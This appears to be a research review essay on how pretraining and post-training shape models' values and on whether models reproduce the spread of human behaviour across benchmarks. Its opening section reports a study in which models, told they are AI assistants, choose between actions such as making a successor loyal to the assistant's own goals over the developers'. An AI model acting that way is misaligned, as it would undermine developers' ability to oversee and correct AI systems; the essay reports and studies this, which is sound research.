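A model that judges human conduct well may still expect an AI system to behave badly. *Alignment Pretraining* trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. For one version, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most of that text. For two others, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations.

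They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The added documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, with nearly 3,000 documents of each type per scenario, and did not cover the other 1,503. The table shows how often base models chose the bad action.

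| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text was not far from guessing. Adding bad examples brought its score to that level on one set of questions and had no effect on the other, so the evidence that bad examples do harm is weak. Good examples had a much larger effect, which extended to questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

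The effect also persisted after all four versions went through the same post-training on example conversations and preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version pretrained on ordinary text. Oddly, the version pretrained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one.

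Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training, with far fewer tokens, worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, models given the late examples made bad choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% for models that had them throughout. This suggests that a model's expectations about AI conduct remain easy to change late in pretraining.

All these figures come from models choosing between two written options, and the researchers trained each version only once. Making such a choice is close to predicting what an AI assistant would do. The choices are weaker evidence of how a model would act over a long task with real tools, which these models were not capable enough to attempt.

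### What post-training keeps and what it changes

The reward models that score answers during post-training inherit some preferences from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked achievement words such as "success" higher, while Gemma-based models ranked relationship words such as "love" higher. The pattern reversed when the researchers asked for the worst thing.

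The pretrained models' own probabilities showed the same difference. To find the words that separated the two families most, the researchers compared the probabilities that their chat versions gave to each answer. If p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's, the score is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would produce from dominating the comparison. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.01 and Llama gives it 0.4, the score is 0.76. If the probabilities are one in a billion and one in a million, the ratio is 25 times as large but the score is nearly zero. For one pair of models, "Freedom" had the highest score of any word and "Love" had the lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs compared.

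Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same human preferences. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from other developers still had a large gap after more than 630,000, although their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model. The experiment shows that the same preference data can produce different reward models from different base models, though one-word answers are a crude measure of values.

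In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that the example answers used early in post-training can quickly change the opinions a model expresses. They trained Llama and Qwen base models on one of two sets of examples and asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The first set, WildChat, contains real conversations with a chatbot, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Training a small Llama model on it raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all within the first tenth of training. The second set, Alpaca, contains artificial instructions and answers, 67% of them supportive on these topics. Like WildChat, it was not meant to teach opinions, but training on it raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points and left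 the share of neutral answers almost unchanged.

Later training on standard preference data usually changed these opinions little, though two of three methods raised support for action on climate change by 20 and 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effects to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same position. When they created pairs with opposite positions, the DPO method raised support for immigration by 53 points. The PPO method had almost no effect, probably because it penalizes departures from the starting model.

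These results are compatible with inherited differences between reward models, because an opinion about immigration and a preference for "love" over "freedom" can change at different rates. Bhatia and colleagues did not vary pretraining, so they can't say how much it determines a model's final values. Measuring that would require combining several kinds of pretraining text with several kinds of post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closer by varying the pretraining text and holding post-training constant, but its post-training examples mostly concerned misuse by people, and few covered the kinds of AI misconduct it tested. Post-training aimed at that misconduct might have closed more of the gap between 9% and 34%.

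## Whether models reproduce the spread of human behaviour

A model can correctly predict what people usually do and still be wrong about how much they differ. If 60% of customers return extra change, a simulation in which all of them return it gets the most common choice right but misses the other 40%. The kind of error a model makes about this spread gives some evidence of what caused the error.

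### What underfitting should look like

Suppose two equally large groups answer a question on a numerical scale. One group averages 2 and the other 4, and the answers within each group have a variance of 1. A model that misses the grouping does best to predict the answers of both groups pooled. The pooled average is 3, and the variance is

variance within groups + variance between group averages = 1 + 1 = 2.

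The model predicts this same distribution for both groups, so it shows no difference between them. Its standard deviation is about 1.4 times the true one within each group.

Likelihood training favours this extra width because it penalises confident errors heavily. If we treat all the distributions as bell curves, predicting an average of 3 and a variance of 2 gives a loss 0.5 bits per answer higher than knowing the groups. With the same average and a variance of only 0.5, the loss is 1.7 bits higher. When a model's predicted average is off by b, the variance that minimises its loss is the true variance plus b².

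Underfitting should therefore make answers too varied within groups and too similar between them, while leaving the spread of the whole population about right. If answers are too narrow across the whole population, that probably has another cause. Language models underestimate the probability of rare sentences, as described earlier, but the missing probability went to malformed text rather than to the most common answers.

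This test assumes that the answers are random draws from the model's predictions. If they are instead best guesses, chosen to minimize squared error, a model that has learned less does give narrower answers. In the example, a model that has learned the groups would guess 2 for everyone in the first and 4 for everyone in the second. These guesses have a variance of 1, half that of the population. A model that has not learned the groups would guess 3 for everyone, with no spread. In general, the standard deviation of such guesses divided by that of the true answers equals the correlation between the guesses and the true answers.

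### How narrow the answers are

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on records of economic games and personality questionnaires. It compared the average and spread of answers from seven of the best models with those of human answers on nine tasks. One of the seven was Centaur-70B, a Llama model further trained on psychology experiments.

| Model | Standard deviation relative to people's | Error in the average (in human standard deviations) |
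|---|---|---|
| Centaur-70B | 93% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 0.31 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 63% | 0.46 |
| GPT 4.1 | 62% | 0.38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 61% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53% | 0.26 |

The narrow spread may arise partly because the models give their best guess for each person. In eight of the nine tasks, the model predicts a particular person's answer, and the researchers then combine these predictions into a distribution. Claude Opus 5 predicted individuals best of all 20 models and has the narrowest spread in the table.

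In the ninth task, the model sees only the rules of a game, so it has no particular person to predict. The researchers measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the answers would have to move, on average, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. The distance was 26.7 for Claude Opus 5 and 16.9 for Centaur-70B, compared with about 2 for resampled human answers. But DeepSeek V3.2, a general-purpose model, did as well as Centaur. The distance also includes errors in the average answer, so it doesn't measure spread alone.

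Business experiments show the difference between average and spread more directly. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine published experiments with 11 models in place of people. In one, a shop must order stock before knowing demand. People tend to order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, and nearly all the models made both mistakes. But people's orders for the high-profit product covered a wide range, while even the strong models kept choosing the same few numbers. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the difference in spread accounted for over 70% of the distance between its answers and people's in four of the nine experiments. In two others, the distance came mostly from a wrong average.

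A narrow spread also makes experimental effects look too large. Psychologists often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the averages are 4 and 4.5 and the standard deviation is 1, d is 0.5. A model with the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.25 gives a d of 2.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo et al., 2026) reports large errors of this kind in simulations of 15 social-science experiments. Ye, Huo and colleagues created Chiron by training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on human behaviour, and compared it with the original Qwen model and three frontier models.

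| Model | Average error in Cohen's d | Error in response distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Chiron | 0.22 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, unadapted | 0.80 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.25 | 0.126 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.96 | 0.140 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3.90 | 0.164 |

The errors in d exaggerate the differences between models. As the standard deviation approaches zero, d grows without limit, so a few conditions with nearly identical responses can dominate an average over only 25 effects. In one study, each of the three frontier models produced a pair of conditions with no variation. The models differ much less in their errors on the response distributions, which cover averages and standard deviations.

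Answers that vary too little also produce false findings. Where the human data showed no significant effect, Chiron also showed none in 14 cases, while the other four models each did so in only 2 to 5. But Chiron reproduced fewer of the effects that were significant in the human data, 20 compared with 29 to 31 for the other models.

### Simulated people who resemble each other

Developers could try to restore the missing variety by describing a different person in each prompt. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested this with eight models and 1,144 invented people, each defined by 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. They compared the models' answers to a 44-question personality test with those of 2,058 Americans.

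In seven of the eight models, the simulated people formed tighter clusters than real people did. Their answers fell into a few groups near the centre of the human answers and left the tails empty. The paper calls this persona collapse. The share of real respondents whose answers were close to those of at least one simulated person ranged from 6% to 80% depending on the model, and adding more simulated people barely increased it.

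The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, would have ranked best on variety alone, but it had the lowest coverage because most of its simulated people gave combinations of answers that real people don't give.

The models responded to the descriptions. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, invented people assigned high and low levels of a personality trait differed by an average of 13.7 standard deviations. Personality researchers call a difference of 2 huge. The model exaggerated the differences between groups and made the members of each group too similar, whereas underfitting should make the groups harder to tell apart. The contrast is partly artificial because real people don't have assigned levels, but it is hard to explain as a failure to learn that the groups differ.

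### Limited capacity

Larger models predict human answers better on some tests. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 data sets of opinions, choices and judgements from people in more than 130 countries and tested 45 models with up to 405 billion parameters. A model scores 100 if it predicts exactly what share of people gave each answer, and 0 if it does no better than treating all answers as equally likely.

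Suppose 70% of people would flip a switch to divert a train. An even split is wrong by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 60% is wrong by half as much and scores 50, while one that predicts 100% scores −50. (The researchers actually divide by the average error of an even split over the whole data set, so that evenly divided questions don't cause a division by zero.)

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size for both base and post-trained models. Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models were closer to people on the whole. Capacity therefore probably limits how much models learn about human answers. But a total score can't show whether the small models' answers varied too little or too much.

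Hu and colleagues also asked five leading models to predict the answers of particular groups, using questions on which groups differ strongly. The models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower than they did for the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice, at 9.9 points, and smallest for men and women, at 1.2. This is consistent with underfitting, which would make models miss differences between groups, though these models were post-trained.

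Limited capacity explains other results less well. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put survey questions to eleven models without describing any respondent. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters matched people's party preferences much more closely than one with 14 billion, but matched their attitudes to immigration less closely. Persona collapse also persisted in Qwen models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the smallest covered the human answers best.

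Further training provides the best evidence against capacity as the main cause of narrow answers. Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour. The models' match to human distributions improved by 46% to 63%, while their predictions of individuals improved by only 4% to 12%. So even a small model has the capacity to match human distributions much better on these tasks. However, the training examples were of the same kinds as the test questions, and a small model might not have the capacity to reproduce every kind of human behaviour.

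### Post-training

Post-training can narrow the spread of a model's answers even when the model has learned how people differ. Training on rewards usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The optimal model then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, raters give the first 1 point more reward, and β is 0.5. The first answer's probability then rises to 92%.

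Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with versions trained to follow instructions. This instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed. The benefit shrank almost linearly as people's answers became more divided (correlation −0.94), and tuning lowered the score on the most divided questions. The researchers estimated that tuning added 6.5 points directly, probably by improving instruction following, and subtracted 1.7 points by making the models' answers less varied.

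The base models' advantage on divided questions is limited evidence that they learned how people disagree. A model that always predicted an even split would also do well on those questions and badly on ones with a consensus. The base models may have done this to some extent, since the best of them scored only 15.9. The study also read the base models' predictions from their token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, so the comparison changes both the training and the method of measuring predictions.

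BehaviorBench contains a cleaner comparison, which the paper doesn't discuss. It includes two sizes of Socrates, a model for predicting social-science survey responses. At each size, developers trained one version on example answers (likelihood training) and another with DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. At both sizes, the DPO version did better on all eight tasks that involve predicting individuals. The likelihood-trained version came closer to the human distribution on six of the nine distributional tasks.

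On one question about personality, where the smaller model was given only a person's demographics, its distance from the human distribution was 0.55 after likelihood training and 0.93 after DPO. Capacity can't explain the difference, because both versions are the same size. The result fits likelihood training's tendency to cover all the common answers, though the distances don't directly show which version gave a narrower range of answers.

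Ye and colleagues also blame post-training for the frontier models' large errors in simulated experiments, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The models come from different developers and differ in size, data and design. Qwen's developers also seem to have post-trained the unadapted model, since the researchers switched off reasoning in all the models in another test. Chiron's advantage could also come partly from its prompts, which differed from the other models'.

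Further training to play characters made persona collapse worse. Xiao and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained on characters from literature. Coverage of the human answers fell from 47% in the original model to 16% in the character-trained version, which chose the neutral middle option for 84% of its answers. Similar training also narrowed a Qwen model's answers. Xiao and colleagues didn't test base models, because those don't reliably follow instructions to play a person, so they can't say how much of the collapse was already present after pretraining.

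### Prompting and sampling

The way researchers sample a model's answers can narrow their spread without changing the model. Sampling software usually has a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1, two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% keep those probabilities. At T = 0.5 they become 69% and 31%, and at T = 0 the model always gives the more likely answer.

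Zhang and colleagues found that adjusting temperature and related settings brought models closer to human distributions fairly consistently. With these adjustments, some open models matched or beat proprietary models at default settings. Asking a model to explain its reasoning first had mixed effects and mainly changed the average. In one experiment on ordering stock, it raised the average order from 9.2 to 10.0 units, closer to the human average. It improved the match to the human spread in only a few experiments. When models justified repeating the same decision each round, their answers tended to be further from people's, often because they varied too little.

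Some post-trained models can also estimate how much people disagree better than their own answers reproduce that disagreement. Hu and colleagues found that tuned models matched people much better when asked to state the percentage choosing each option than when the researchers read the probabilities the models assigned to the answers. A model might report that 40% of people would refuse, but almost never refuse when answering as one of those people.

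Adding personal details to a prompt doesn't reliably help. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fuller profiles made predictions of individuals more accurate but sometimes worsened the match to the population. Simulating more people reduced random variation, and results stabilized at about 50 to 100 people, but the systematic error remained.

The best estimates of an uncertain quantity vary less than the quantity itself, so some apparent narrowing is expected. Ye and colleagues found that models' estimates of Reddit users' personalities vary less than the users' own reports, and they treat this as a distortion. For GPT-6 Sol, the standard deviation of the estimates was 41% of that of the reports. But the correlation between the two averaged only about 0.26. The best estimates at that level of accuracy would have had only about 26% of the reports' standard deviation, so GPT-6 Sol's estimates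 were, if anything, too varied.

### Behaviour missing from text

In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three months of records from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, covering 2.12 million interactions such as watching, liking, searching and buying. Fewer than 10% of opportunities led to an action such as a like or a purchase, and models overestimated this engagement by 40% to 60%. People rarely post about a video they scrolled past, so text corpora contain little direct evidence of how often this happens.

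The simulated users were also too alike. Chen and colleagues divided the typical difference between periods of one user's behaviour by the typical difference between users. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones, so simulated users differed from each other only a little more than each one varied between periods. This resembles a model that has missed the groups in the opening example. The models had each user's past behaviour in the prompt and did use it. A large Qwen model predicted users' actions at close to chance without this history and clearly better with it.

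They also found that real users often expressed strong anger in conversations with customer service, while simulated users stayed neutral or polite. Post-training is a more likely cause than text missing from the training data, because angry complaints are easy to find online.

Results from Centaur, Chiron and the models that Huang and colleagues trained show that training on records of behaviour can improve the spread of answers, but not why. Further training supplies behaviour that was missing from the corpus, but it can also undo the effects of post-training. To separate these effects, researchers could train a base model and its chat version on behavioural records, and train copies of both on the same amount of ordinary text. The records should help the base model too if missing behaviour is the cause, whereas the base model should have had roughly the right spread from the start if post-training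 is the cause.

None of these studies ran that experiment, and none sampled answers from base models of several sizes and measured the variance within and between groups, which would test directly for underfitting. On present evidence, post-training and the use of best guesses explain why answers vary too little better than limited capacity does. Limited capacity and missing text more plausibly explain wrong averages and the failure to reproduce differences between groups.

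### Moral conduct

Most of these benchmarks measure opinions, personality, business decisions and economic games. SimBench also includes choices from Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas in which someone has to die. Models did worse on these and on choices between gambles than on questions about opinions and attitudes. On a questionnaire about manipulating others, leading models often predicted people's answers less accurately than a guess that split people evenly among the options. But in dilemmas and questionnaires, people only say what they would do.

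Xiao and colleagues gave their invented people 131 moral scenarios, each with five possible ratings. They measured variety as an effective number of ratings, which is 1 if everyone gives the same rating and 5 if all five are equally common. The smallest Qwen model scored about 1.2, and on 17 scenarios all 1,144 people gave the same rating. The Llama model trained on literary characters had the most varied moral answers, at 4.3, although it had collapsed badly on personality. Political views explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral answers in any model. Without human answers to the same scenarios, we can't tell which model had the right amount of disagreement.

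One of the business experiments comes closer to testing moral conduct. A manufacturer has a private forecast of demand and sends a message about it to a supplier, who decides how much capacity to build. Although the manufacturer can gain by exaggerating, people's messages tend to follow their forecasts, and suppliers tend to trust them. All 11 models reproduced the first tendency and ten reproduced the second. But a model can reproduce both tendencies and still get the proportion of liars wrong. Even though base models appear to represent honesty and fairness internally, they may not accurately predict how many people act on them.

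An error in spread matters most for rare conduct. Suppose willingness to cheat follows a bell curve and only the 2.3% of people more than two standard deviations above the average commit a serious fraud. A model with the right average but 0.6 times the human standard deviation would predict 0.04%, about fifty times too low.
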